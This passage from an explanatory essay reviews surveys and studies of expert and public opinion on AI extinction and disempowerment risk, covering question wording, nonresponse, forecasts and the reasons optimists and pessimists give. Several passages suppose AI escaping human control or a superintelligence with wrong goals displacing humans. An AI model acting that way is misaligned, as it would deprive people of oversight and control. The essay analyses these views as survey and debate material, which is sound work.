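| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median probability of extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
| Mean probability | 16.2% | 18.3% |
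| Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | by 2047 | by 2042 |
| Even chance that machines can take over every occupation | by 2116 | by 2098 |

The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a small share of them change their minds. The averages also don't show how much respondents disagreed. In 2023, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026).

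AI Impacts also asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. TIME's *Katja Grace* quotes one of them: "authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population". In 2023 more than half of researchers thought this deserved substantial or extreme concern, and in 2024 between 69% and 72% did. About as many worried that dangerous groups would get powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Only 46% were as concerned about a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals.

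Researchers therefore worry more about authoritarian control than about AI escaping human control, but no more than about AI helping people cause a disaster. These answers don't show which outcome researchers think is more likely, because someone might be extremely concerned about a 1% chance of extinction and only somewhat concerned about a 50% chance of more surveillance. The scenario about rulers doesn't mention permanence or world government, so a researcher thinking of the facial recognition that Chinese police already use could choose "extreme concern" without expecting lock-in anywhere.

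Two smaller studies found similar worries about power. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three areas of AI risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%). If everyone answered, the gap is about nine people, too few to say which worry is more common.

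*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers from universities and leading AI companies. They most often raised concerns about the concentration of power and rapid progress out of public view. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep more of the systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use, which Forethought warns could give a few people exclusive access. The interviews can't show how common these views are among AI researchers generally.

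### How much the wording matters

In 2023 AI Impacts asked about outcomes like extinction in four ways. According to its *FAQ* about its methods, the median answer was 5% for three versions of the question and 10% for the other. The version with the higher median covered only catastrophes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, which cannot be more likely than all the ways AI could destroy humanity combined. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result shows how rough the estimates are.

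Wording affects forecasts of dates even more. AI Impacts asked some researchers for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task, and asked others how likely this was by each of several given years. The first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second group's put it at 34. The gap between forecasts for "every task" and "every occupation" is larger still, at 56 years in the latest round, and Grace and colleagues do not know why it exists, given that occupations consist of tasks.

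Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. This is still compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher might put a 10% chance on catastrophe if asked for a number but think first of jobs or misinformation if asked what worries them.

The phrase "permanent and severe disempowerment" is the biggest problem for comparing the catastrophe claim with the control claim. A worldwide dictatorship that used AI to stay in power forever would leave nearly everyone powerless, so some respondents may have counted it. Others may have left it out because a human would still be in charge. The 10% therefore can't be divided into a risk of extinction and a risk of tyranny. Adding a separate estimate for tyranny to it, such as Davidson's 10% for a coup in the United States, might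 count some of the same outcomes twice.

People often omit this detail when they repeat the number. On TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, described the median view as a 10% chance "that this technology kills us all if we keep building it". The survey question included outcomes in which people survive, and it didn't mention what happens if companies stop.

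Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and their median answer was also 10%. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Someone who asks a chatbot how dangerous AI is may therefore get the survey result back and mistake it for an independent estimate.

### Who answers

About nine in ten of the researchers invited in 2024 did not reply, and their views may differ from those of respondents. Of the respondents, 51% gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. If only 25% of nonrespondents would have said the same, the share among everyone invited would be about 28%.

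A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that it overrepresented worried researchers, because those who aren't worried about AI might not bother to open the survey. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. This makes it less likely that, for example, one country or career stage distorted the result, but people who responded could still hold different opinions from otherwise similar people who didn't.

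The bias could also go the other way. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find people to survey. These researchers have seen the newest models, but they are paid to build them, so it is hard to say whether including more of them would raise or lower the estimates.

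In November 2026, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at one Swedish university said 60% to 80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others thought the risk was low, and a third group said nobody knew enough to make an estimate. An average of the estimates would leave out this third group, whose answer may be the most accurate.

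Being an expert in AI doesn't make someone an expert in its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. They might worry more if they knew the arguments. But people who were already worried are also more likely to have studied them, so a link between knowledge and concern wouldn't show which caused the other.

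### Whether researchers want AI to go faster or slower

In December 2024, 34% of the researchers surveyed said a faster pace of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future, while 29% chose the current pace and 34% a slower one. The share who chose a much slower pace had risen from 5% to 9% in a year.

Since 51% of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment and only 34% wanted slower progress, at least one in six must have seen that much risk without wanting a slowdown. The survey had no question about their reasons, but they may have thought that a slowdown would only help less careful developers, or that the benefits were worth the risk. Researchers agreed more about changing the direction of research, with 72% wanting more work on AI safety.

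These answers predate the incidents of 2026. In October 2026, the website Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers and found that nearly 40% wanted to slow the most advanced AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. That is slightly more than the 34% in December 2024, but the sample was small and Cybernews worded its question differently, so the comparison can't show how much the incidents changed researchers' minds.

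In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked researchers about a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median researcher thought the argument for this loop had about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median forecast was only a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of AI matching humans at every task, but an 80% chance within thirty years. Most researchers therefore expected the acceleration that the claims about catastrophe and control assume, but many thought it would take long enough for governments to respond.

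### Forecasters who keep score

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts alongside *superforecasters*, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting world events. In its spring 2026 survey, published as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. To count as AGI, AI would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

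An 80% chance of AGI by 2100, with half of that probability falling before 2050, means roughly a 40% chance by 2050. AGI therefore becomes more likely than not only after 2050.

Short-term forecasts about AI can be checked, unlike estimates of extinction. At the start of the survey in April 2026, the best model could complete software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours, with 80% reliability. The median expert expected the task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling about every seven months. That is slower than the 4.7 months AISI had estimated in February for computer security tasks. The institute that ran the survey says recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

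If the experts also expect AGI too late, governments have less time to prepare than a date of 2050 suggests. But the institute's finding is about what AI can do and doesn't cover how people will use it. An expert could be ten years late about AGI and still be right that it won't cause a catastrophe. Even an expert who gets the date right could be badly wrong about the danger, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinction or worldwide tyranny.

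### Where optimists and pessimists part ways

In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first released in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong studied the reasons people give for their views on AI risk. They used language models to analyse 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an American interview show, and break each guest's argument about AI risk into its premises. They then compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones to find the premises on which the two sides disagreed.

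On average, about 40% of the basic disagreements were over cause and effect, 26% over what will happen in the future, 19% over current facts, and only 11% over values.

Pessimists most often argued that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would leave no place for humans. They also often argued that technology would advance faster than people could supervise it. Optimists replied that there is no credible path to superintelligence soon, and that AI systems, being designed by people, will lack the drives that evolution gave animals.

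One guest, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that AI will improve gradually and that people have always developed countermeasures to new technology. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting, decisive advantage. By contrast, another guest, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, argued that controlling a superintelligence forever would require extremely complex software that never had a bug, and that a fatal mistake would leave no second chance.

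Both regard extinction as unacceptable. One basic disagreement is whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. The measured speed-up of research at Anthropic is relevant here, though LeCun could reply that faster progress on benchmarks is not progress towards superintelligence. They also disagree about whether people could recover from a serious failure, which measurements of speed cannot settle.

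LeCun is less optimistic about who will control AI. TVW quotes him as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will determine what information people see. His two views are consistent if he thinks openness protects people from both dangers and that excessive fear of extinction could lead governments to restrict openness. Forethought shares his worry about centralised control but not his confidence that breakthroughs will spread in time. Their disagreement about how quickly a leader loses its advantage therefore matters to both the control claim and the catastrophe claim.

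The study is limited because podcast guests are not a random sample of experts and language models did most of the analysis, though two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked. Koçak and colleagues looked at disagreements about extinction, jobs and personal relationships, not about authoritarian control. People who argue about surveillance may well disagree more about values, such as how much privacy to give up for safety.

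### What the public wants

The American public agrees more about the pace of AI development than AI researchers do. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same about promoting innovation and slightly fewer about competing with China.

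The poll doesn't show that the public shares the experts' reasons. A truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job, and about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as to keep AI under human control. Someone who wants AI to slow down because of unemployment might change their mind if the government generously supported people who lost their jobs.

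Thiel expects fear of technology to make people accept a much more powerful state. The poll found plenty of worry and strong demand for government action, but people wanted the government to control AI, not citizens. They also had little confidence in politicians. Few thought either main party was better at handling AI, and 67% disapproved of President Trump's performance on it. That distrust could make voters reluctant to accept sweeping new powers, at least while AI has not caused a disaster. A better test of Thiel's prediction would be to ask people whether they would accept specific measures, such as government access to their conversations with AI, and to ask again after a serious attack.
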